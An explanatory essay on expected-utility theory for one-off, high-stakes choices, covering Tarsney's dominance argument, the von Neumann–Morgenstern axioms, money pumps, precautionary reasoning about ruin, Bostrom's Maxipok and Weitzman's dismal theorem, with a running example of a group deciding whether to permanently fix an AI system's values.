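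Compared with the safe option, fixing the values has a 90% chance of adding 15 to total value and a 10% chance of subtracting 85. For any given level of total value, fixing the values raises the total to at least that level if the gamble succeeds and the safe total would have fallen short by 15 or less. It brings the total below that level if the gamble fails and the safe total would have exceeded it by less than 85. If the background makes the safe total equally likely to fall anywhere from 15 below the level to 85 above it, the chance of being raised to the level is proportional to 0.9 × 15 = 13.5, and the chance of being brought below it is proportional to 0.1 × 85 = 8.5. Fixing the values therefore makes the total more likely to reach that level.

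Under Tarsney's Sufficiency Theorem, the option with the higher expected value dominates if the height of the background's probability curve never changes by more than a certain factor between any two points no further apart than the range of possible payoffs. That factor is the expected upside divided by the expected downside, here 13.5 ÷ 8.5, or about 1.59. The range in the AI case is 100. To meet this condition, the background must be wide enough, and its tails, the parts of the curve far from the centre, must fall no faster than exponentially. A bell curve fails however wide it is, because its height falls by a larger proportion with each step outwards.

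A Laplace distribution, which consists of two exponential curves back to back, barely satisfies the requirement on tails. The table shows the chance of reaching three levels of total value with Laplace backgrounds centred on zero. It gives the width of each background as its interquartile range, the width of the interval that contains the middle half of the probability.

| Total value of at least | No background: fix / safe | Interquartile range 69: fix / safe | Interquartile range 347: fix / safe |
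|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% / 100% | 88.9% / 90.9% | 64.8% / 64.4% |
| 85 | 90% / 100% | 57.6% / 50.0% | 51.2% / 50.0% |
| 100 | 90% / 0% | 45.7% / 37.0% | 48.4% / 47.1% |

With the narrow background, the safe option is still more likely to reach a total of 0, but with the wide one, fixing the values is more likely to reach any given total, including those not in the table. For backgrounds of this shape, this dominance begins at an interquartile range of about 157. Above that, even a very cautious agent who cares about total value should fix the values, if she accepts dominance and the case's invented numbers.

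Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, independently proved a related theorem. If one of two gambles with finite expected values has the higher expected value, some independent noise will make it dominate the other. The noise can be a bell curve except for a small share with thicker tails. For an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10, they constructed noise with a standard deviation of $3,525. The theorem doesn't show that anyone actually faces such noise.

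For ordinary choices, the background does not have to be very wide. Tarsney considers an agent who is 95% sure that the background lies within 500 lives of its centre. The agent can take an action that has a 50% chance of causing one death and a probability p of saving two people. The action has positive expected value if p is above 25%, and it dominates doing nothing if p is above about 25.2%. If it might save 2,000 people instead of two, the thresholds are 0.025% for positive expected value and about 0.3% for dominance.

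Tarsney counts this gap as an advantage. On his theory an option is permissible unless another dominates it, so people may refuse long shots with a slightly higher expected value. Suppose someone can either save a fixed number of lives for certain or take a very small chance of an astronomically good future. The long shot dominates only if its probability exceeds roughly the number of lives the sure option saves divided by the background's interquartile range. With 10 lives and a range of a billion, the threshold is about 1 in 100 million.

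### Is the background wide enough?

A choice that decides the whole future has payoffs as large as the value of that future, so the background uncertainty must be even wider. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that civilisation descended from Earth might support the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. If that is the outcome worth 100, background uncertainty with a Laplace distribution needs an interquartile range of about 1.6 × 10⁵² lives. Only about 10¹¹ humans have ever lived, so uncertainty about how good their lives were is far too narrow.

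The rest of the universe might provide enough uncertainty. Cosmologists know of no upper limit to its size, and Tarsney shows that one standard way of assigning probabilities to its volume produces tails much heavier than exponential. Nobody knows how many inhabited planets there are either. If thirty other civilisations each faced an independent gamble like the one in the AI case, their combined value would have a standard deviation of about 164, slightly more than the Laplace background has at the turning point. The tails would still be too thin, because the total could never exceed 3,000, but uncertainty about the number of civilisations could thicken them. An infinite universe would be harder to handle, and Tarsney leaves that problem mostly open.

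The background's independence from the gamble is also doubtful. If an attempt to fix an AI system's values fails because the task is much harder than people thought, civilisations elsewhere have probably failed at it too. The background would then tend to be worse when the gamble fails, and the theorem would not apply.

The argument also works only for someone who cares about the total value of the universe. Tarsney argues that it partly extends to people who care only about a family or a nation. But an agent who cares only about humanity's future has little background chance left when a single choice decides that future. If she cares about the difference her choice makes rather than the total, chance in distant galaxies does not help at all. On Tarsney's theory, she may then take the safe 85.

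## What justifies expected utility without any repetition?

Most decision theorists defend expected utility without appealing to averages, usually by citing a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1944. The theorem concerns one agent's preferences between gambles at one moment and does not assume repetition. If her preferences meet four conditions, she ranks gambles by their expected utility, whether she will face a thousand of them or only one.

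### The four axioms

A, B and C stand for outcomes or gambles over outcomes. A ≻ B means that the agent prefers A to B, and A ~ B means that she finds them equally good. ApB is the gamble that yields A with probability p and B otherwise.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | She can compare any two options | A ≻ B, or B ≻ A, or A ~ B |
| Transitivity | If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C | If A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C |
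| Independence | If she prefers A to B, she prefers a gamble with A as a prize to the same gamble with B in its place | If A ≻ B, then ApC ≻ BpC for every C and every p above 0 |
| Continuity | If B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B, however bad C is | If A ≻ B ≻ C, then ApC ~ B for some p between 0 and 1 |

Transitivity covers ties too, so if A ~ B and B ~ C, then A ~ C. The axioms imply that swapping a prize for an equally good one leaves a gamble equally good. The theorem also assumes reduction, meaning that a gamble whose prizes are further gambles is as good as a simple gamble with the same final probabilities.

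Most of the justification comes from the independence axiom. Suppose a group might lose control of its AI project before it gets to decide anything. If that is equally likely whichever plan the group has made, then independence implies that it doesn't affect which plan is better.

### The proof

The proof is short if there are finitely many outcomes. Take the futures worth 100, 85 and 0 from the AI case and add a mediocre one worth 40. By completeness and transitivity, any finite list of outcomes has a best and a worst, here 100 and 0. (If the agent found those two equally good, every outcome would tie and there would be nothing to prove.)

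Between two gambles that can yield only the best or the worst outcome, the agent always prefers the one with the higher chance of the best. For example, one gamble might offer a 90% chance of the best outcome and the other an 80% chance, with one spin of a wheel settling both. We can mark the wheel so that both gambles yield the best outcome on the same 80% of it and the worst on the same 10%. On the remaining 10%, the first gamble yields the best outcome and the second yields the worst. By independence, only this 10% matters to her choice, so she prefers the first gamble because she prefers the best outcome to the worst.

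By continuity, each outcome in between is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst. Only one probability of the best outcome makes them equally good, because a higher one would make the gamble better and a lower one worse. The proof defines the outcome's utility as that probability, as in the holiday example. For the agent with the square-root curve, 85 has a utility of 0.92 and 40 a utility of 0.63.

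Suppose another plan has a 95% chance of 85 and a 5% chance of 40. By independence, replacing each prize with its equivalent gamble leaves the plan exactly as good. Its only final prizes are now 100 and 0, so by reduction it is as good as a single gamble with a 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.63 ≈ 0.906 chance of the best outcome. Fixing the values has a 0.9 chance of the best outcome, so by transitivity she narrowly prefers the plan.

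The same steps rank any two options. An option that yields each outcome o with probability p(o) is as good as a gamble whose chance of the best outcome is Σ p(o) × u(o), which is the option's expected utility. Conversely, anyone who ranks gambles by expected utility satisfies all four axioms.

The proof also shows why a person who chooses only once should multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and add the results. The sum is the chance of the best outcome in a single gamble that she finds exactly as good as her option, so it does not have to be an average over many tries.

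### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not fix the utility function or make utility linear in value. An agent with the straight-line curve and an agent with the square-root curve both satisfy the axioms. *Why you must maximize expected utility*, an online essay from 2012, says that these utilities represent the trade-offs between risks that a person is willing to accept, not necessarily how good each outcome is. On this view, she has to decide which gambles she would take, because decision theory cannot work that out from how much she values the outcomes.

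The axioms do require consistency between choices. In *On expected utility, part 2* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of someone who wants to go for a walk but has heard that deer may come and eat her garden. She would give up ten walks to save the garden from certain destruction. Even if she says nobody can estimate the chance of deer, she still has to go or stay. If she goes, she is treating the chance as less than 10%, and that commits her in other choices, such as whether to bet on the deer or on a draw from an urn.

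The theorem also takes the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem covers cases where the agent has only credences, and it derives both credences and utilities from preferences between acts. But it requires the agent to have preferences about some very odd acts, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of an act that results in a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

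Above all, the theorem binds only people who accept its axioms. Some people reject continuity for catastrophes, and several rival theories drop independence. Completeness is doubtful too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether an agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching age sixty. Whole futures for humanity would differ in many more ways. Many theorists therefore require only that an agent *could* fill the gaps in her preferences without violating the other axioms. Several utility functions may fit an agent's incomplete preferences equally well, and they may rank the option of fixing the values differently.

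### One life for certain, or a small chance of a thousand

A proof about consistency may not persuade someone whose best option will almost certainly achieve nothing. Carlsmith's main case is a choice between saving one life for certain and taking a 1% chance of saving a thousand. *Expected Utility Maximization* (Carlsmith and Balasubramanian, 2024) presents it as a choice between two charities. One would pay for an intensive treatment that saves a single patient. The other would give a thousand patients an old medicine that has a 1% chance of working against a new strain of their disease. The medicine will work for all of them or for none, so the second charity saves ten lives in expectation but has a 99% chance of saving nobody. Repetition would not help, because if the medicine fails against this strain once, it will fail every time.

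Carlsmith would take a 1% chance of saving a thousand lives even if nobody ever faced another choice, because he thinks that many lives are worth the risk. To make this more intuitive, he breaks the small chance into coin tosses. Many people would give up saving one person for certain for a toss that saves five on heads. They would also give up saving five for certain for a toss that saves fifteen. Someone who would make both trades should also prefer a 25% chance of saving fifteen to saving one for certain, even though the gamble will probably save nobody.

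Suppose an agent finds saving any number of people for certain exactly as good as a coin toss that saves twice as many or none. Applying this comparison seven times makes saving one person for certain as good as a 0.78% chance of saving 128. A 1% chance of saving a thousand offers better odds and more lives, so the agent should find it better than saving one person for certain.

This leaves some room for caution, since she could demand 2.68 times as many lives at each toss and still need fewer than a thousand after seven tosses. But an agent whose utility is the square root of the number of lives saved demands four times as many at each toss. She rates the sure rescue at 1 and the 1% chance at 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.32, so she saves the one person without breaking any axiom. If an agent's utility has no upper limit, then however small the probability, some number of lives is large enough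 to make her give up the sure rescue. Carlsmith regards this as a warning sign, and it is one reason he is interested in utility functions with an upper limit.

In another of his arguments, the 1% chance of saving a thousand people is a draw from an urn of 100 numbered balls, where ball 1 saves everybody. Bob, one of the thousand, has no reason to care whether ball 1 or ball 2 saves him, since both are equally likely. Moving his rescue to ball 2 therefore seems to make no difference. If we keep moving people until each ball saves ten, the long shot becomes a certainty of saving ten people, which is clearly better than saving one.

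The agent who chooses may care about each move even though it is neutral for the person we move. The agent with the square-root curve would welcome every move, because it makes the result less risky. She can prefer saving ten for certain to saving one for certain, but still prefer saving one for certain to the original gamble. The argument works only if her utility is already linear in the number of lives saved, which the axioms don't require.

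### What everyone would prefer beforehand

Carlsmith's remaining argument is about the people at risk. A thousand people are drowning, and a rescuer can either save one of them at random or take a 1% chance of saving them all. Each person has a 0.1% chance of surviving under the first option and a 1% chance under the second. All of them want her to take the gamble, so refusing does not seem to help anyone.

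This does not presuppose expected utility. When a person can only live or die, almost every theory of choice favours the higher chance of living, as with Peirce's two packs. But the people at risk no longer all agree if they know in advance whom the sure option would save. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian reply that this person's identity should not matter. Giving each person an equal 1 in 1,000 chance can't be morally worse than saving one arbitrary person for certain. The gamble is better than the equal chances, so it is also better than saving the known person. Carlsmith adds that if identity did matter, all thousand people should be willing to pay to keep the rescuer from finding out whom she would save.

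The reply is persuasive in the drowning case, but when each person faces more than two possible outcomes, everyone may want caution. If everyone affected by an AI system's values shared equally in the resulting future, and each had the square-root curve, they would all prefer the safe 85.

Extinction is a harder test because most of the people who would lose from it do not exist yet. Carlsmith mentions careers spent preventing a 1% risk of existential catastrophe. For a smaller example, an island might have 1,000 inhabitants, each with 40 years left to live. If they survive, 100,000 descendants will live there over the centuries, for 80 years each. The islanders discover a treatment that has a 99% chance of giving each of them 20 extra years and a 1% chance of killing them all.

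The treatment raises each islander's expected remaining life from 40 years to 59.4, so all thousand may well want it. Together they gain 19,400 expected years, but the 1% risk of extinction removes 80,000 expected years of their descendants' lives. If only people who already exist have to consent, everyone can agree to a gamble with a large expected loss of life.

Imagining what the descendants would want does not restore the agreement. If the islanders die, the descendants never exist, so nobody has missed out on a life. The treatment would also affect who has children and when, and so who is born. People who would exist only without the treatment might want the islanders to refuse it, while those who would exist only with it would want them to accept.

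Alternatively, we could ask what someone would choose if she did not know which of these possible people she was, or whether she would ever live. She would refuse the treatment if she counted never existing as missing out on 80 years, and accept it if she counted never existing as no loss. The argument then requires a view about the value of creating people, which the argument in the drowning case did not.

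The coin-toss argument avoids this difficulty because it relies only on the chooser's preferences. If she cares about future lives as much as present ones, she can give great weight to preventing extinction, whether or not the people who would benefit have preferences of their own.

### Money pumps

The coin-toss argument relies on independence, as the theorem does. Philosophers often defend the axioms with money pumps, which are series of offers that lead an agent to pay for something she could have kept for free.

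Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) begins with an academic in 1955 whose preferences form a circle. She prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, because it has more prestige for slightly less money. For the same reason, she prefers the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But she prefers the assistant post to the full professorship because it pays a lot more. She starts with an offer of the full professorship. The dean charges her $20 to swap it for the assistant post, $20 to swap that for the associate post, and $20 to swap that for the full professorship, so she ends up with her original offer and $60 less.

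She can avoid this if she knows which trades are coming. She foresees that accepting the second trade would lead her back to the full professorship with less money, because she would then accept the last one. She prefers the assistant post to that, so she stops after the first trade.

Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The dean tells her that she can pay a small fee to keep the full professorship and end the meeting. If she refuses, he will offer her the associate post in exchange for it, and if she refuses again, the assistant post. Reasoning backwards, she sees that she would take the assistant post at the last step, and so would take the associate post at the step before. Her first choice is therefore between the associate post and the full professorship minus the fee, and she pays. Yet she could have kept the full professorship without paying by refusing every offer.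 Her preferences have led her to a plan that is worse, by her own standards, than another she could have followed, and the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes that the money itself is not the point.

A similar argument supports independence. Suppose an agent prefers a guaranteed 85 to a 90% chance of 100 because she likes having a guarantee. When both chances of winning are halved, neither option offers a guarantee, and she prefers a 45% chance of 100 to a 50% chance of 85. This violates independence, because each new option is the corresponding original option mixed with the same 50% chance of 0.

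Now suppose a coin toss decides whether a rival ruins the future before she can act. On tails, the future is worth 0 whatever she has planned. On heads, she can fix the AI system's values or take the safe outcome. Before the toss, she prefers the plan of fixing the values on heads, which gives her a 45% chance of 100. If the coin lands heads, she then prefers the safe outcome, which is worth 85. A trader could charge her before the toss to switch from the safe plan to the risky one, and charge her again after heads to switch back. She would pay once on tails and twice on heads, and end up with the same outcome she would have had without trading.

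If she has foresight, she refuses the first switch because she knows she would reverse it. But suppose she can wait for the toss and then choose freely, or pay a small fee to commit now to fixing the values if the coin lands heads. If she waits, she will take the safe outcome on heads, so waiting gives her a 50% chance of 85. She prefers a 45% chance of 100 even after the fee, so she pays. Yet she could have had the same 45% chance for free by waiting and then fixing the values.

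She has in effect given something up to choose before hearing useful news. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this aversion to free information among the possible drawbacks of departing from expected utility. It also reports a general result by the economist Peter Hammond that only an agent whose preferences have the structure of expected utility can carry out the plan she judged best at the start, whatever sequence of choices she faces. In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, however, Gustafsson distinguishes several versions of independence, which differ in how much they support expected utility and in what a defence of them has to assume.

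An agent can also try to escape the money pump by describing the outcomes in more detail. Mark Machina's example is a mother with one treat and two children who would rather toss a coin than simply give the treat to either child. Her preference seems to violate independence unless getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from simply being given it, which she may reasonably think it is. But fine enough descriptions could excuse any choice. Our academic could say that a full professorship she might have kept for free differs from the same post without that history. Gustafsson would count two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference, and he denies that it is rational to care about this one. That seems right for the academic, but it means that the money-pump argument depends on an earlier judgement about what a rational person may care about.

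### One gamble in several stages

Money-pump arguments seem not to apply when there is only one choice. A group that will set an AI system's values only once can object that nobody will offer it a series of trades.

Gustafsson, however, is criticizing the structure of the agent's preferences, not any single act. His argument requires only that the trades are possible and that the agent would know about them in advance. *Why you must maximize expected utility* considers the further objection that perhaps an agent could violate the axioms only when nobody can exploit her, and that someone trying to save the world will not face a series of similar choices anyway. The essay replies that an ideal reasoner could work out in advance what to do in every situation she might face. She would then make a single choice between complete plans, and the axioms describe what it takes for such a plan to have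 a consistent aim. If she wants to save as many lives as possible, it would be strange for the better plan at 12:01 to depend on whether she had a chance to choose at 11:59.

Another reply needs no second choice. Suppose the agent chooses, once and for all, a 45% chance of 100 over a 50% chance of 85. One ball drawn from an urn of 20, numbered 1 to 20, determines the result. Her option pays on balls 1 to 9, and the other pays on balls 1 to 10. After she chooses, someone draws a ball and at first announces only whether its number is above 10. If it is, both options yield 0. If it is not, her option has a 90% chance of paying 100 and the other would have given her 85 for certain, so she wishes she had taken the other.

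Before the draw, she could have predicted that the announcement would either show that her choice made no difference or make her wish she had chosen otherwise. The odds and prizes are the same as if someone had read out the number at once, and under the reduction assumption, how the news arrives cannot affect how good an option is. *Money pumping*, an online post, uses the same device in a formal proof. It treats a lottery as a mixture of two others, with a first draw that determines which one the agent gets.

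A lock-in could well unfold this way. A 10% chance of failure might combine the chance that the designers were wrong about what is good with the chance that training did not give the system the values they intended. People might learn about one before the other, so a plan for the single choice can be judged at each stage, even if it is too late to change it.

Still, the agent with the urn loses nothing by her regret, since she pays no fee and gets the odds she chose. The example shows that her choice depended on balls 11 to 20, which give the same result under both options. A defender of independence thinks those balls should not have counted. An opponent can answer that they were a real danger before the draw, and that neither option offered a guarantee because of them.

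### Sticking to the plan

Edward McClennen and Mark Machina defend violations of independence by appealing to resolute choice, which means sticking to the plan that looked best at the outset. In the coin-toss version of the AI case, a resolute agent plans to fix the values if the coin lands heads. When it does, she follows the plan, even though she would take the safe 85 if she were choosing afresh. She doesn't need to pay anyone to bind her to the plan, so the money pump fails.

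Gustafsson's argument depends on what he calls decision-tree separability, the principle that whether an option is rational at a given point depends only on what can still happen from there. The resolute agent rejects this principle because she thinks a danger she has already survived can give her a reason to stick to a plan she made before she faced it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether an agent can count on acting against her preferences when the time comes, and compares doing so to the sunk-cost fallacy, as when someone sits through a bad film because she has paid for the ticket. If she cares about keeping to her plans, her preferences at the time should already reflect that, so she is not acting against them. If something outside her control makes her keep to the plan, she is not really making a choice at the later time.

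These are good objections, but not everyone who favours expected-utility reasoning can use them. Zhao's case for maximizing expected value relies on resolute choice, while the money pump for independence works only if a plan does not bind the agent who made it. Anyone who uses both arguments has to explain why a plan binds the agent in one case but not in the other.

After a lock-in, a group would easily stick to its plan because it could no longer change the values it had fixed. Sticking to the plan before then is harder. The group might spend years planning what to do if its project succeeds, and different people might be in charge by then. They would know that many of the dangers the planners feared had not come about. If they now preferred the safe outcome, the resolute answer would require them to gamble humanity's future because of risks that no longer existed. That is hard to accept,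 and it gives independence considerable support even for a choice that people make only once.

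## Does a chance of total ruin put a choice beyond expected utility?

Expected-utility theory weights the badness of a disaster by its probability. *How to value a person's life* explains that, on this view, a 1 in 10,000 risk of losing one's life is 1/10,000 as bad as losing it. Many people find this hard to accept when the disaster would end everything.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that nobody should weigh harms against benefits when an action could cause global ruin. They would instead require the action's proponents to show that it is almost certainly safe. The principle covers only harm that can spread through a whole system. The paper applies it to genetically modified crops, which can breed with wild plants, but not to small amounts of nuclear power, because the damage from an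 accident stays local.

Their case contains two arguments that are easy to confuse. One is about taking a small risk repeatedly. The other is that ruin is infinitely bad, which would matter even for a risk people take only once.

### Small risks that add up

Repeated risks add up in the same way as the separate risks in the case of collective ruin: after n independent exposures to a probability p, the chance of ruin is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Taleb and colleagues use the example of a 1 in 10,000 risk, which adds up like this:

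| Number of exposures | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

As the number of exposures grows, the chance of ruin approaches 100%. Taleb and colleagues conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of ruin "as if it were inevitable". But the table is an argument only against taking the risk repeatedly. Someone who takes it once still faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin. Taleb and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that if a one-off risk is reasonable, so is the next one, and so on until ruin.

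This answer has some force. Suppose a group will accept a total risk of 1%, which allows about a hundred exposures. Once it has survived them, the next exposure carries the same risk as the first, and the earlier ones can no longer do harm. If only what can still happen should affect a choice, as the money pump argument for independence assumes, the group's limit gives it no reason to stop.

Someone who maximizes expected value eventually has a reason to stop. Suppose the future is worth 100, and each exposure adds 0.02 to it if nothing goes wrong. The first exposure carries an expected loss of 0.01, so she accepts it. As the gains build up, she has more to lose. After about 5,000 exposures the future is worth 200, and the expected loss from another exposure equals the gain. By then she has run a 39% chance of ruin. Her policy had an expected value of about 121 at the outset, compared with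 100 for never starting, but most people would call it reckless. An agent with the square-root utility curve would narrowly refuse even the first exposure, so expected utility does not by itself lead to this policy.

The paper's answer is weakest for a choice made only once, such as permanently fixing an AI system's values. The argument could still apply to all the different risks of ruin that humanity takes combined, but the total depends on how many there are. Fifty risks of 1 in 10,000 each add up to about a 0.5% chance of ruin, which is serious but far from certain.

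Ruin is also certain in the long run only if the risks do not shrink too quickly. If each risk is half as large as the one before, starting from 1 in 10,000, the total never exceeds 2 in 10,000. Taking a single large risk can also make survival more likely. If humanity faces a 1% risk of extinction every century, it has only a 37% chance of lasting a hundred centuries. A project with a 5% chance of causing extinction would raise the chance of survival to 95% if its success removed the 1% risk for good, so someone whose only aim was to avoid ruin would have to approve it.

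### Is ruin infinitely bad?

The second argument doesn't depend on repetition. Taleb and colleagues propose measuring harm by adding up the destruction over the whole time it lasts. Ruin lasts forever, so by this measure its harm is infinite. Any probability of ruin above zero then gives an infinite expected harm, which no finite gain can offset.

But a permanent benefit is also infinite by the same accounting. A vaccine that wipes out a disease saves lives in every later generation. Such a gain can last as long as the future that ruin would destroy, although the paper calls potential gains "necessarily finite".

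A more basic problem is that every option carries some chance of ruin, including doing nothing. Suppose that building a system to deflect asteroids has a 1 in a million chance of causing human extinction, and that not building it leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance that an asteroid causes it. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, both options have infinite expected harm, so we can't rank them by expected harm even though one is a thousand times more likely to end in ruin.

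We could rank options by their probability of ruin and use everything else only to break ties. This gives the sensible answer about the asteroid. But exact ties would almost never occur, so the chance of ruin would decide nearly every public choice. A government would have to leave a billion people in poverty if helping them raised the risk of extinction by one part in a trillion. If we reject this rule as well, treating ruin as infinitely bad leaves us with no way to choose.

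Taleb and colleagues try to avoid this result by treating some risks as practically zero. They point out that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. That record is a good reason to think such risks are small, although anyone alive to examine it was bound to find that life had survived. But a practically zero probability of ruin still gives an infinite expected harm. They also say that even slight uncertainty about whether a probability is zero leads to infinities. If so, everyday activities can't be exempted, because nobody is certain that their chance of causing ruin is exactly zero.

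The paper also advises people to remove whatever creates a threat instead of adding a new intervention, which may bring new risks. It compares using modified crops to fight famine to playing Russian roulette to escape poverty. A comparison of options should include unintended effects, but this advice doesn't help against an asteroid, because there is no human activity to stop.

The harm is also finite if the future is finite. Suppose other dangers have a 1% chance per century of ending civilisation. Civilisation would then last about another hundred centuries on average. If all centuries are equally valuable, a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin today shortens that expected future by a hundredth of a century, or one year. That is a very large loss, but a large enough benefit could outweigh it.

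One part of the argument does not depend on infinities. Taleb and colleagues say that people who distrust scientific models should become more cautious, because uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely. An expected-utility maximizer can often agree. Suppose the calculated risk of ruin is 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk is 1%. The total risk is then about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the calculated figure.

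### Refusing at any odds

Someone who puts avoiding ruin above everything else can reject the continuity axiom without calling ruin infinitely bad. She can hold that a guaranteed decent future is better than any gamble with a chance of ruin, however small.

If she keeps the other axioms, she can still use expected utilities, but she has to compare them in order of priority. For example, she can first choose the option with the lowest probability of ruin and use ordinary expected utility only to break ties. This is a consistent version of the rule that infinite harm seemed to leave us with, and it has the same drawback. Suppose a group could fix an AI system's values, with a one in a trillion chance of a future worth 0 and otherwise a future worth 100. She would turn this down for a guaranteed future worth 1.

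The economist Kenneth Arrow discussed a similar case on a smaller scale. Most people prefer five cents to two cents, and two cents to death. By continuity, they should also prefer five cents with some very small risk of death to two cents for certain. Arrow admitted that this seems outrageous at first. In *Valuing life*, Chanel and Chichilnisky (2011) calculate that at $5.5 million per life, a figure used by the US Environmental Protection Agency, three extra cents would justify a risk of about 1 in 180 million.

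They also tested the idea with larger numbers. In 1998, they asked 64 members of a French research centre in quantitative economics to imagine a billion identical pills, one of them deadly. Anyone who took a pill and survived would receive a million francs ($220,000 by their conversion). Thirty-three people refused. If they valued money in proportion to its amount and a risk to their life in proportion to its probability, each of them would be valuing their own life at more than $220 trillion. In 2009, they put the same question to most of the original group and to newer members, and 77 out of 120 refused.

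Nobody took a pill or received any money, so the answers may not show what people would really do. Of the 57 people who answered both times, 15 changed their minds, 12 of them from yes to no. Nine of the 15 had had a child in the meantime, which suggests that some were thinking about their families as well as their own survival.

The refusals also may not violate continuity. Blasco and Chichilnisky (2018), in *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks*, show that ordinary risk aversion can explain them. One utility function that does so is u(x) = −e^(−x/100,000), where x is wealth in dollars and being alive counts as a few million dollars of wealth. A person with this function values a coin toss for $100 or $200 at almost $150, its expected value, so she is not unreasonably cautious about small bets. But she would refuse a coin toss that could lose her $70,000, however much she could win, which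 seems too cautious for someone rich.

If death has a finite utility and extra money always helps, no utility curve can explain someone who would refuse the pill however small the chance of death. As that chance approaches zero, the expected utility of taking the pill approaches the utility of being alive and $220,000 richer. Blasco and Chichilnisky report that some people refused at any odds. But the question Chanel and Chichilnisky describe gave only one probability, and some participants said they might have accepted for more money, so the answers are weak evidence that many of them rejected continuity.

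Chichilnisky's theory adds to expected utility a second term that depends on extreme outcomes and does not fade as their probability shrinks. When there are finitely many options, the theory works roughly like a mixture of expected utility and a rule that picks the option with the best worst outcome. In Blasco and Chichilnisky's example, a person who values her life at $3 million refuses the pill, however large the pile is, if expected utility has a weight below about 93%.

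This example assumes that she is perfectly safe if she refuses, but people run risks of death all the time. If someone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying this year, about half a minute of ordinary life carries a one in a billion risk. One participant who switched from no to yes explained that everyday life involved much bigger risks for smaller rewards. Once we count these everyday risks, death is the worst possible outcome whether she takes the pill or not. The extra term is then about the same for both options, so expected utility decides and she should take the pill.

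Taleb and colleagues would object to comparing humanity's survival with one person's, because everyone dies eventually, and when one person dies crossing a road, others learn to be more careful. They call it "an inappropriate ego trip" to equate such risks with risking civilisation. They are right that people's willingness to cross roads does not show that risks to humanity are acceptable. But although the difference they describe makes extinction much worse than a single death, it does not show that no benefit could justify any chance of extinction. Humanity, like the person with the pill, has no risk-free option.

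### Maximizing the chance of an acceptable future

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a similar-sounding rule that he called Maxipok. Under this rule, people who want to do as much good as possible for everyone should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for a desirable future.

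Bostrom offers Maxipok only as a rule of thumb because its usefulness depends on which futures are likely. It works well if they "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. Suppose every catastrophe is worth about 0 and every other future is worth about the same amount, K. An option with a probability P of avoiding catastrophe then has an expected value of about P × K, so the option with the highest P also has the highest expected value. Unlike Taleb and colleagues, Bostrom doesn't need ruin to be infinitely bad.

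*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from Forethought, shows what can go wrong if futures differ more gradually. In its example, terrorists could soon use biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, so Maxipok implies that we should choose it. But it would also make the future 5% less valuable for ever, by reducing diversity and making society more authoritarian.

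The essay divides the effect of such a choice into two parts. Let P₀ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe without the action, and K₀ the expected value of the future if there is none. Let P₁ and K₁ be the same quantities with the action. If catastrophe is worth 0, the change in expected value is

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

If K₀ is 100, the world government adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 to expected value by lowering the risk of extinction and subtracts 5 by making the future worse. Expected value therefore falls from 99 to 95, but maxipok includes only the gain from the lower risk.

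In the running AI case, following Maxipok means choosing the safe future, worth 85, over fixing the values, which has an expected value of 90. If the safe future were worth only 40, the choice would depend on whether losing 60% of the best possible value counts as a "drastic" loss. If it doesn't, following Maxipok still means choosing the safe future and giving up more than half the expected value.

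Bostrom suggests that there may be few futures of middling value, because a civilisation that is good enough might keep improving until it is close to the best possible. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and still not care, or avoid learning it so as not to change. This reply is especially strong for a lock-in, because permanently fixing an AI system's values may also prevent the later improvement that would bring a mediocre future close to the best one. The rule is therefore least reliable when the choice is about which values to fix.

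### The dismal theorem

So far, the main way to make ruin outweigh everything else has been to assume that it is infinitely bad. In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman showed that an expected loss can be infinite even if every possible loss is finite. This happens only if the probability of extreme losses falls too slowly to offset their increasing size. He called this result the dismal theorem and applied it to climate change.

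For example, let c be people's future consumption as a fraction of today's, and let utility be −1/c. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a climate catastrophe that would cut consumption to 1/2 with probability 1/2, to 1/4 with probability 1/4, to 1/8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each outcome is half as likely as the one before, but its utility is twice as negative, so each contributes −0.01 to the expected utility. Because there are infinitely many outcomes, the total is minus infinity.

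Weitzman argued that something like this could happen when scientists have too little data to rule out extreme climate damage. Chanel and Chichilnisky say this implies using all current resources to prevent future catastrophes, which they consider unacceptable.

The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the probability distribution has heavy enough tails and utility falls steeply enough as consumption approaches zero. Under the utility curves that Weitzman used, society would pay almost any amount to remove even the tiniest chance of losing all consumption. Nordhaus doubted that people have such preferences, and pointed out that many plausible probability distributions do not have heavy enough tails.

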